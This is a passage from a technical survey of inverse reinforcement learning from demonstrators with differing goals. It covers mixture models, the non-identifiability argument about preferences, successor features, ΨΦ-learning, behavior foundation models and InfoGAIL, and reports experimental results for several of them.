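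*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) builds on a general version of this pattern. If two mixtures of $M$ types agree on all combinations of up to $2M - 1$ observations (three for two types), they also agree on all larger combinations. In the paper's problem, the learner chooses its own actions and sees the rewards it receives, but one of $M$ hidden reward functions applies in each episode. In some environments, the learner can never return to the same situation within an episode, so it can't observe the repeats that the table relies on, and the hidden reward functions aren't identifiable.

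Their learner can still find a nearly optimal policy. If two models predict the same distribution of experiences under every policy, the same policy is best in both, so the learner doesn't need to know which model is true. Finding a good policy also takes far fewer episodes than recovering the hidden reward functions. With two reward functions, making the policy ten times closer to optimal takes about 100 times as many episodes, while making the model ten times more accurate takes at least 10,000 times as many. Someone who watches demonstrations has less to go on than this learner because they can't see the rewards, but they also may not need to know which mixture is the true one if they only need to predict or act well in familiar conditions.

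Even when the data contain the answer, an algorithm may miss it. In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) grouped 1,000 unlabeled trajectories from two versions of an 8 × 8 grid. One version was ordinary, and in the other, moves tended to end in the worst neighboring cell. Their method estimates how the environment responded in two separate stretches of each trajectory. It then pools all the trajectories to find the few directions in which these estimates differ systematically, and compares trajectories only along those directions. It put 96.6% of the trajectories in the right group, while EM from random starting points got 73.2% and guessing would get 50%.

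Accuracy rose sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long, about three times as long as it takes for the starting state to stop affecting where the system is. The demonstrators behaved identically in both groups and only the environment differed, so these numbers don't measure how well goals can be told apart. The method mainly requires a situation that both groups often encounter and in which they differ. For goals, the obvious counterpart is a situation both groups often encounter in which their goals lead them to act differently.

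### Separating goals from consistency

In most mixture methods, all demonstrators share one temperature, the parameter that sets how consistently they pursue their goals. These methods can therefore only attribute a driver's wandering between lanes to a different goal, even if the driver has the usual goal and pursues it less consistently.

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) lets both goals and temperatures vary. Its model has $K$ reward functions and $H$ temperatures that all goals share. Each trajectory has one reward function and one temperature, which makes $K \times H$ kinds of demonstrator. With two goals and two temperatures, for instance, some demonstrators pursue each goal consistently and others erratically. A version of EM estimates the rewards, the temperatures and the share of trajectories with each combination.

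They prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine all of these, including the number of goals and temperatures. The proof assumes that the observer knows the features and how the environment works, that demonstrators can get from any state to any other, and that every combination of goal and temperature occurs. It also assumes that each trajectory keeps the same goal and temperature throughout. The proof works because, in an endless trajectory, an observer could count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, which gives the policy, and then convert the policy into a reward function and a temperature.

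That conversion needs a rule for choosing among the shaped and scaled alternatives. Zhu and colleagues consider only reward functions that average zero over the actions in each state and have a fixed overall size. The zero average has the same form as the condition that Rawat and Rust mention, but Zhu and colleagues adopt it as a convention, and it may not hold for the demonstrators. The commuter who loves driving onto bridges and the one who doesn't care get the same reward function. The theorem therefore lets us sort people by their behavior in the recorded environment, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions of what they would do if a bridge closed.

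For finite trajectories, a length of

$$T \ge 2KH|S| - 1$$

is enough. With one state and two kinds of demonstrator this gives three choices, as in the table above. It is a sufficient length, so shorter trajectories may also work.

Zhu and colleagues ran simulations on an 8 × 10 grid with two goals and two temperatures, for which the formula gives 639 steps. When trajectories were ten steps long, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting of individual trajectories, because ten steps contain little evidence about who took them, even if the groups are well known. Longer trajectories improved both. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters found the correct numbers of goals and temperatures in 90–100% of runs, depending on the setting.

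They also fitted models with the same number of groups but a single temperature, and these predicted the data worse. When there were two goals and two temperatures, the log-likelihood was only about 0.002 lower per action, but over 1,000 actions this makes a typical trajectory about nine times less probable.

The real data were GPS tracks of 79 white storks on autumn migration, divided into 140 tracks, each covering one bird in one season. The best model had four reward functions and three temperatures. Two favored flying southwest, one with more stops than the other. A third reward function favored staying in the north, and the fourth favored flying far south. The fit did not use the birds' ages, but the birds that flew southwest with fewer stops averaged 0.17 years old and those that stayed north averaged 2.40. This age gap is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences among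 the birds.

The evidence is stronger for several temperatures than for four goals. On the selection criterion, the best model with a single temperature was 179 points worse than the selected model, while a model with three goals and three temperatures was only 1.75 points worse. The theorem doesn't guarantee the result, because the sufficient track length with 7,893 map cells as states is 189,431 daily steps, and the tracks average about 74. Three of the twelve combinations of goal and temperature contained almost no birds.

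It is also unclear whether the temperatures measure randomness. Birds with higher temperatures took less direct paths and tended to fly ahead of the others. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that leading storks circle irregularly as they search for rising air, which their followers then use. If so, the leaders' apparent randomness had a purpose, and the model represented it as a higher temperature because none of its five features described rising air.

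### A shared goal with individual differences

Other methods assume that everyone has the same underlying goal and attribute the remaining differences to error or style. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe demonstrator $i$ by the reward

$$r_i(s,a) = (\theta + \epsilon_i) \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

together with an individual temperature. The weights $\theta$ are the true goal, and $\epsilon_i$ is that person's mistaken view of it. The method, IRLEED, needs identity labels because it has to collect each person's trajectories before it can estimate the person's bias and temperature.

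Beliaev and Pedarsani's method often learns to act better than its demonstrators. In a simulated moon-landing task with erratic and biased demonstrators, its policy earned 1.34 times the return of the best demonstrator, while a comparable method that ignored differences between demonstrators earned 0.81 times. But Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true goal $\theta$ isn't the only solution. Only the sum of $\theta$ and each demonstrator's bias $\epsilon_i$ affects behavior, so $\theta$ could be zero, with all preferences counted as bias. Penalizing large values of $\epsilon_i$ discourages this solution but doesn't guarantee that the inferred $\theta$ is the true goal.

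The travelers at the three forks show what can go wrong. One has a weight of +1 on left turns and the other −1. The deviations are smallest when $\theta$ is 0 and the travelers' biases are +1 and −1. Under IRLEED, the travelers would then appear to share a goal of indifference to which way they turn, and to badly misunderstand that goal. Ignoring their differences altogether gave the same zero reward.

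Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, treat differences between demonstrators as differences in style. For example, tennis players all want to win, but some rush the net and others wait for mistakes. Each strategy's reward is the sum of a shared task reward and a strategy reward. A penalty keeps the strategy reward small so that anything common to all strategies ends up in the task reward. The method requires each demonstration to be labeled with its strategy and assumes that everyone performs the task nearly optimally.

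In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving a one-legged robot forward, the learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 and 0.943. A method that fitted one reward function to all the demonstrations reached 0.51 and 0.89. These tasks favored the first method because the researchers had trained the simulated demonstrators on the structure it assumes, the sum of a task reward and a bonus for being different. In a physical test, ten people guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls.

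Both methods define the goal as whatever the demonstrators have in common. That makes sense for table tennis, where somebody knows beforehand that all the players are trying to return the ball. But this definition also counts any habit everyone shares as part of the goal. If all the drivers in a dataset tailgate, neither method can classify tailgating as a mistake.

### What mistakes can reveal

Imperfect behavior can also help the observer, because a demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a version of this for demonstrators who are still learning. If the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, behavior reveals the preferred action in each state and, in general, nothing more. If the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal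 choice rule, the frequency of inferior actions shows how much worse those actions are, and the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function.

Systematic mistakes can be informative too. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that watching several imperfect experts alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of reward functions that fit.

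In each case, the observer has to know something about how the demonstrators fall short. For example, the observer can learn about the rewards from the optimist's walk only if they know that this person is an optimist.

### Failing at the opposite goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without such knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner includes all of the person's skills and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and has to work out which $p$ and $R$ produced it.

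Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one, some planner maps it to the observed policy. For example, let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. If $p$ and $R$ explain the behavior, then so do $-p$ and $-R$. A chess player who wins every game may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and always choose the worst moves for that goal.

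In the soft-optimal choice rule, this swap reverses the signs of both the reward and the temperature and leaves their ratio unchanged, so it is the scaling ambiguity with a factor of −1. All the methods above exclude it by assuming that temperatures are positive, which means that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. This assumption is easy to overlook, but no recording supports it. New environments helped with shaping, but they don't help here because someone who gets everything backwards does so in every environment.

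When data comes from many people, even the number of goals can be ambiguous. Suppose half the people in a population usually choose A and half usually choose B. The two groups may have different goals and pursue them competently, or everyone may want A and half of them reliably fail to get it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices from each person would not distinguish them.

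Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Turning a program for $p$ and $R$ into one for $-p$ and $-R$ takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Some absurd explanations are also very short. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person never makes a mistake. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, and this one adds almost nothing to a description of that policy.

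They also argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate and why it sways them less for wine. This part is a conjecture, and it is open to an objection. Human behavior is itself very complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might work through goals and biases, as brains presumably do. The realistic account would then be about as short as any other.

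The objection is reasonable, but it only brings the realistic account to a near tie. Under the usual prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favor the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. However, searching for the worst option takes about as much code as searching for the best, so the prior barely favors either account. The exact difference also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some languages would favor the realistic account, but choosing one would require reasons other than the data.

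Another response is that this is ordinary philosophical skepticism, like wondering whether an evil demon is behind everything one sees. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay on the argument, discusses a comparable case in physics, where two theories make the same predictions about everything and the choice between them has no practical consequences. But a machine meant to help the chess player would do opposite things under the two explanations. Another essay, *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, similarly argues that errors about human preferences matter in practice and that simplicity doesn't remove them. The argument therefore has force when a learner has to serve someone's goal, but much less when it only has to predict what people will do next.

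People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behavior, and call these *normative assumptions*. Inferring goals may need only a few of them. In the optimistic scenario in Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), someone has to label only a few examples, such as by marking a particular influence on a decision as a bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more systematic version, which collects behavior on tasks with known rewards and uses it to learn how to infer rewards from behavior.

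The chess example shows why such labels are valuable. If the observer knows that the player wanted to win a particular game, and the player won it, the observer can rule out the explanation in which every move in that game is backwards, which no number of unlabeled games would allow. To apply the result to other games, the observer must still assume that the player approaches them the same way. That assumption becomes riskier as the tasks become less alike, since someone who is excellent at chess may be hopeless at saving money. It is riskier still when the label describes one person and the next trajectory comes from another.

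## Separating shared features of the world from each agent's preferences

Demonstrators with different goals still act in the same world. A driver who hates tailgating and one who doesn't mind it use the same roads, and braking slows both cars equally. A learner can therefore build one description of the world from everyone's trajectories and keep only a short list of weights for each demonstrator. The mixture methods did this for the reward at a single moment by writing it as a weighted sum of features. *Successor features* extend this approach to future rewards.

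### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for a learner whose goal changes while its environment stays the same. For example, an animal values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry, but both stay where they were. They use the same weighted sum, $r_w(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot w$, in which the weights $w$ form the *preference vector*. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted total of each feature:

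$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

In words, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much of each feature an agent can expect to meet if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The weights stay constant over time, so we can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

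Anyone who knows a policy's successor features can therefore calculate how good it would be for any goal of this form without running it again.

The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, because anything can be a feature, even the reward itself, as Barreto and colleagues point out. But using the reward as a feature requires a new feature for every new goal, and the approach only saves work when a few features serve many goals.

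### Borrowing from agents with opposite goals

Suppose two agents collect coins in the same grid. The features count red and green coins, in that order. The red collector has the preference vector (1, −1), so it likes red coins and dislikes green ones, and the green collector has (−1, 1). The table shows their undiscounted successor features at a junction. For example, if the red collector goes right and then follows its usual policy, it picks up one coin of each color.

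| Agent | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Red collector | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Green collector | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

For the red collector, left is worth 3 and right is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so it goes left. For the green collector, left is worth 1 and right is worth 3, so it goes right.

Suppose a new learner wants green coins and doesn't care about red ones, so its preference vector is (0, 1). It multiplies every entry in the table by its own weights. Going right and continuing like the green collector is worth 3, and nothing else is worth more than 1, so it goes right. A learner who wants only red coins has the vector (1, 0) and goes left, which is also worth 3. Each learner uses data from two agents with opposite goals and adopts neither goal. The data must still contain something useful to the learner. If the only recordings came from the green collector, both directions would be worth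 0 to the learner who wants red coins.

This way of choosing is called *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest value under any of the known policies:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_k \ \psi^{\pi_k}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Here $k$ runs over the known policies and $w$ is the learner's own preference vector. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well from every state as each policy it draws on.

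The learner can also do better than any single agent's policy, because it chooses again which policy to follow at every step. Suppose a learner likes both colors equally and goes left. It first collects three red coins, like the red collector. If the green coin on the left is still within reach, the green collector's policy is now more valuable, so the learner switches and collects that coin too. It earns 4 in total, while following either agent's policy throughout would have earned it at most 3.

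Barreto and colleagues tried this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times. Their learner stored what it had learned under each set of values, and its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others.

### Learning the pieces from demonstrations

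That learner could observe its rewards, but recordings of other agents contain neither rewards nor features. Filos and colleagues recover both with ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "Sci-Fi"). The method needs identity labels but no goal labels. It fits one preference vector $w_k$ and one set of successor features $\psi_k$ to each agent $k$.

It begins with behavioral cloning. The method assumes that agent $k$ makes soft-optimal choices, with $\psi_k \cdot w_k$ as the value of each action, and adjusts both factors to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The loss is the average over agent $k$'s recorded steps of

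$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\psi_k(s,a) \cdot w_k\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\psi_k(s,a') \cdot w_k\right)}$$

On its own, this is ordinary behavioral cloning with an unusual output layer. Any $\psi_k$ and $w_k$ with the right product fit the data equally well, and nothing yet makes $\psi_k$ a prediction about the future.

The *inverse temporal-difference loss* supplies that meaning. If $\psi_k$ really is a discounted total of future features, then the difference between its values at two consecutive steps must be what the agent met in between:

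$$\phi(s_t,a_t) \approx \psi_k(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, \psi_k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

For example, if the red collector's successor features are (3, 0) before a step and (2, 0) after it, and there is no discounting, the step had features (1, 0), which is one red coin. Ordinary temporal-difference learning computes successor features from known features, while the inverse version works back to the features from successor features that explain behavior. Training alternates between the two losses. All agents share the same $\phi$, so a step must have the same features whoever takes it, which lets one agent's recordings help explain another's.

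The same reward can still be divided into features and weights in different ways. If we replace the red and green counts with their sum and difference and adjust everyone's weights to match, all rewards stay the same. Filos and colleagues add a penalty that favors preference vectors with few nonzero entries. In their own coin world, the first three learned features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins, although the method never received color names.

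These two losses need only recordings, and they produce a reward function $\phi \cdot w_k$ for every agent. Filos and colleagues prove that these rewards are correct up to shaping and scale, the ambiguity described in the previous section. The full ΨΦ-learning method adds the learner, which finds its own preference vector by fitting $\phi \cdot w$ to the rewards it receives, and these rewards also help train $\phi$. The learner then chooses actions by generalized policy improvement over its own policy and those of the other agents.

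The learner's own rewards also give it a common scale for comparing two agents' policies, which behavior alone can't provide. If $\phi \cdot w$ matches the learner's actual rewards and each $\psi_k$ correctly totals $\phi$, then each $\psi_k \cdot w$ is the true value of agent $k$'s policy for the learner. Shaping in the demonstrators' recovered rewards then doesn't distort the comparison.

Rarely taken actions are a bigger problem. The inverse temporal-difference loss covers only steps that agents took, and the red collector hardly ever goes right at the junction, so its entry of (1, 1) for that action would come mostly from how the neural network generalizes. Because the rule picks the highest estimate, an overestimate could send a learner down a path nobody has tested. Filos and colleagues reduce this risk by training two estimates of the successor features and acting on the more pessimistic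 one.

### Tests on roads and grids

The main tests used a simulated highway on which the learner watched the five nearest cars while learning to drive. When the other cars shared the learner's goal, pure imitation learned fastest, and ΨΦ-learning was competitive with it. When the other cars were useless as examples, imitation failed, and ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which did best. When the other cars had various preferences about speed, lane and following distance, ΨΦ-learning clearly beat every other method.

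The useless cars stood still, so this case shows that the learner can ignore bad examples, but it doesn't test skilled drivers with opposing goals. The video game FruitBot comes closer to that test. The learner had to collect fruit and avoid other objects. It watched one agent that collected everything, one that avoided fruit and collected the other objects, and one that acted at random. It still learned better than the methods without successor features, but the evidence is weak because each result comes from only three training runs.

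To check the recovered rewards, the researchers trained a new agent on them and measured how well it did on the true task. A score of 1.0 means it did as well as an agent trained on the true rewards. The score was 0.92 on a simulated roundabout, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for three other imitation methods. In the coin world it was 0.77, compared with 0.64 to 0.73. On FruitBot it was 0.35, no better than the 0.37 from cloning. Since the environment stayed the same, a heavily shaped reward function could also score well on this test.

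On roundabout recordings held back from training, plain cloning predicted other drivers' actions correctly a little over 80% of the time, and so did ΨΦ-learning when it used recordings alone. ΨΦ-learning's accuracy rose to about 95% only when the learner also drove and received rewards for a series of tasks. So separating features from preferences didn't improve prediction by itself, but it let the learner's own experience improve the features it used to model the other drivers.

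Filos and colleagues then changed the learner's goal in the coin world and compared ΨΦ-learning with SQIL, a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The best possible score is 1.0.

| New goal | ΨΦ-learning, at once | SQIL, at once | ΨΦ-learning, after one episode | SQIL, after one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect red, avoid green | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
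| Collect green, avoid red | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Avoid both | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

SQIL also reached 1.0 on every goal, but only after 100 episodes. ΨΦ-learning needed one because its learner had only four weights to re-estimate from the rewards. The new goals favored ΨΦ-learning, since they all concerned colors that its learned features already represented.

### How far the learner can fall short

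Filos and colleagues also bound how much reward the learner can lose compared with the best policy for its goal. The bound grows with the distance between the learner's preference vector and the nearest demonstrator's, with errors in the features and successor features, and with how far ahead the learner looks. A learner with accurate estimates and a goal close to some demonstrator's should therefore do nearly as well as possible from the start. Adding agents with very different goals doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the estimates stay accurate, because only the nearest demonstrator's preferences enter the bound.

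The guarantee is loose in practice. The learner who wants only green coins has the vector (0, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the green collector's (−1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9 and features no larger than 1, the formula allows a loss of 20, far more than the coins are worth. Errors also build up over time, so with the same discount factor, being wrong about the reward by 0.01 per step can add as much as 2.4 to the loss. The bound also assumes that each demonstrator's policy is optimal for its goal, while the method models demonstrators as soft-optimal. The bound is best used to see which quantities matter.

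### Limits of the split

The method can only represent goals that are weighted sums of its features. Suppose a collector wants one coin of each color and has no use for more. A second red coin is then worth nothing, which no fixed weight on red coins can express. A feature for "completed a pair" would solve this if the state records which coins the agent already has. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people who choose features by hand may leave out important aspects of the environment. Learned features can have gaps too. Filos and colleagues found that their method did poorly when $\phi$ had too few dimensions, while extra dimensions did little harm. If no demonstrator cares about something and the learner's rewards don't depend on it, nothing in training requires a feature for it.

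Still, the learner should lose only a little performance if a goal is nearly a weighted sum of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to goals that the features can't express exactly, and the bound from Filos and colleagues also includes the error from this mismatch.

The assumption of soft-optimal choice is harder to relax, because regular habits and mistakes show up in the fit as preferences. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know the driver's goals than for a learner that only reuses useful behavior, because the learner evaluates that behavior by its own rewards.

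Filos and colleagues also leave out strategic situations, in which the best action depends on how others will respond. The green collector's successor features, (0, 3), describe a grid where nobody else was collecting green coins. If the learner starts taking them, fewer are left, and the green collector may hurry or change its route. The recorded successor features would then be wrong even if the recordings had been perfect. So the method handles agents with opposed goals better than agents who compete with each other.

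Finally, the computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators, because each has its own successor features. This is feasible for five nearby cars but not for a million drivers.

### Reusing the features for new people

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) replaces the separate successor features with one shared set. The learner first practices many tasks with known rewards in the same environment to learn which features tend to matter. For a new demonstrator, the learner starts from the average of the preference vectors it has learned, then adjusts this average and the shared successor features until they explain the demonstrations. In one test, it practiced collecting one kind of fruit per task and then watched a demonstrator with an 80% preference for red fruit and 20% for orange.

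Across this test and two driving simulations, it matched the demonstrator better than other methods did with about three times as many demonstrations. Practice mattered most in the hardest simulation, a roundabout, where the version without practice did poorly. The drawback is that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrators want, which is another way of supplying outside knowledge about goals.

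The same split works for opinions about text. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually fit a single reward function to all of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Giving only the majority's answer always leaves the same 49% unhappy, and giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The paper's model instead learns reward features that all raters share and a vector of preference weights for each rater. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights from a few examples.

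Like ΨΦ-learning, the model needs identity labels, here an anonymous number for each rater. In experiments with large language models, its advantage over a single reward function grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed. The theory also shows that with a fixed group of raters, some error about people outside the group remains however many ratings each member gives. For a fixed total number of ratings, its error bound is lowest when each rating comes from a different person. But one rating gives very little information about a person's weights, so learning individual preferences probably requires several ratings from each person.

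### Imitation without naming the goal

A learner that only needs to imitate a demonstrator doesn't have to infer the preference vector. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train a policy until its successor features match the demonstrator's. At each stage, they use the difference between the two as temporary reward weights. If the demonstrator collects three red coins and no green ones, and the learner currently collects one of each, the weights are (2, −1), so the learner is rewarded for red coins and penalized for green ones until the two match.

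On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, this method beat competing methods by 16% in average normalized return. It needs the demonstrator's states but not the actions, so it could in principle use video or motion capture. However, the temporary reward disappears once the learner succeeds, leaving a policy but no estimate of the goal. The method also assumes one demonstrator. Averaging the red and green collectors would give a target of (1.5, 1.5), which neither aimed for.

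*Behavior foundation models* go further and learn policies for a whole range of goals before seeing any demonstration. Their starting point is a separate feature for every state, which makes any reward that depends on the state a weighted sum. The successor features then record how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state, a quantity called the *successor measure*. That list would be far too long to store, so the model compresses it into two learned functions, $F$ and $B$, each of which outputs a short vector:

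$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z, \qquad z = \text{average of } B(s)\,r(s) \text{ over sampled states}$$

The vector $z$ corresponds to the preference vector, and $F$ to the successor features. Training needs recorded or simulated experience but no rewards, and it produces a policy for every $z$. The user can then specify a task with a reward function, a target state or a demonstration, and the model returns a policy without further training. Compression again limits the method to linear rewards. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the returned policy is optimal if training has succeeded and the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features.

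These models have advanced quickly. At the end of 2024, *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* noted that this approach had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple movement, and presented a version that matched agents trained on a single task with full access to its rewards. In 2025, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues introduced Meta Motivo in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Meta Motivo controls a simulated human body, which it can direct to follow a movement, reach a pose or maximize a reward, and it was competitive with methods built for each task. Later that year, *BFM-Zero* brought the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, using a single policy for all three kinds of task.

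Imitation has also become fast. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) used a pretrained behavior foundation model to produce an imitating policy in about a minute from four trajectories per task. Two methods that learn each task separately took between five and six and a half hours, although this comparison excludes pretraining time. The standard model got much worse when the researchers changed the physics, for example by making the simulated body heavier. A version that plans for unfavorable changes held up better and took five to ten minutes. The test favored these models in one respect, because the "expert" trajectories also came from a pretrained behavior foundation model and so showed behavior that such a model can represent.

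Meta Motivo is the most relevant of these to mixed data because it was trained on a large collection of motion capture recordings without goal or identity labels. It assigns each trajectory its own $z$, the average of $B(s)$ over the states in the recording. A second network learns to distinguish recorded movements from the model's own, and training pushes the model's policies to look like the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues added this step because these models can collapse into a few useless policies when the training data covers too little of what the body can do.

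Giving each trajectory its own vector avoids the need for identity labels, but it means that everything one person did can no longer be combined. The vector also describes a movement better than it describes a goal. It corresponds to a reward for being in states like those in the recording, so if someone walks across a room to fetch a cup, the inferred reward is for walking poses as much as for reaching the cup. Tirinzoni and colleagues mention that the people in such recordings are generally not following "purposeful" policies. This hardly matters for reproducing a movement, but a robot that had to fetch the cup from a different shelf would need information about the purpose of the walk.

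## Models that treat intention as a hidden variable

Meta Motivo computes each trajectory's vector with a fixed formula. Other methods instead learn a *latent intention*, a number or vector that is supposed to represent what an agent is trying to bring about. These methods need neither goal labels nor identity labels. However, they train the latent intention for a particular purpose, such as making behavior recognizable or predicting where a trajectory will lead, and it can serve that purpose well without representing anyone's goal.

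### Reading a code back from behavior

One of the first such methods extends *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the policy, acts in a simulator. The other, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrators', while the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator can't distinguish from theirs. GAIL assumes that all the demonstrations come from a single expert, so nothing in its training keeps different kinds of behavior separate.

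Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave the policy an extra input, a code $c$, so that it becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. In each round of training, the program draws a code at random and holds it fixed while the policy drives a simulated trip. The discriminator scores how closely the trip resembles the demonstrations, and a third network, $Q$, guesses the code from the behavior. Training rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations and for making the code easy to guess. Without the second reward, the policy could simply ignore the code. That reward is

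$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\right] + H(c) \le I(c;\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the behavior, and $I(c;\tau)$ is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the behavior reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is one bit. If $Q$ is always right and certain, the first term is zero and the total is one bit. If the behavior reveals nothing, the best $Q$ can do is give each code a probability of 1/2, and the total is zero.

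Li and colleagues tested the method on camera images from a driving simulator, using 80 unlabeled human recordings each of turning and overtaking. For turning, one code produced turns from the inside lane and the other produced turns from the outside lane. For overtaking, the codes separated passing on the left from passing on the right. $Q$ assigned 81.9% of the state-action pairs in the human overtaking data to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering algorithm and 50% for guessing. Ordinary GAIL didn't separate the two sides, and its car passed on the right and then swerved to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to GAIL's discriminator, which checks individual state-action pairs rather than whole trips.

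Their own $Q$ also takes single pairs as input, because whole trajectories of images would take too much computation. This can go wrong on the road with three forks if one code produces left-right-left and the other right-left-right. Half the turns at each fork are still left turns, and the code can be identified from any single turn, so both rewards are as high as they can be, even though neither traveler took either route. The problem disappears if the state includes the previous turns, and Li and colleagues gave their driving networks the car's last two actions.

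### Why the code may capture style

Drivers who take a corner from the inside lane and drivers who take it from the outside lane have the same goal but reach it in different ways. Li and colleagues don't claim that *InfoGAIL* recovers goals, and they list expertise, habits and preferred strategies among the hidden factors that its code might capture. A similar paper, *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), calls its code a "latent intention" and lets the reward function depend on it. Its demonstrations come from several tasks, so the most visible differences between them are more likely to be differences in goals. What the code represents therefore depends mostly on how the demonstrations differ.

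When actors differ in both style and goal, training favors whichever is easier to recognize. Suppose half of a group of taxi drivers keep to the left lane and half to the right. Half the drivers in each lane avoid a toll, but this is visible at only one step in 200. If a two-valued code represents the lane, it can be recognized at every step, and the average reward from $Q$ is one bit. If the code represents avoiding the toll, the average is about 0.005 bits. The code will almost certainly come to represent the lane, even if the passengers only care about the toll.

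A code with more values could represent both, but someone has to choose the number of values and how common each one is before training. Ess-InfoGAIL, a later model in this family, performed worse when the number was wrong.

### Values for hypothetical intentions

Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, start with less information: sequences of observations, such as videos, without actions or rewards. They define an intention $z$ as a reward function $r_z$, and write $P_z$ for how the state changes when an agent acts optimally for that reward. Their *intention-conditioned value function* is

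$$V(s, s_+, z) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1} \sim P_z(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s_+) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

This is the expected discounted number of visits to the outcome $s_+$ by an agent that starts in state $s$ and acts on intention $z$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s_+)$ is 1 when the agent is at that outcome and 0 otherwise.

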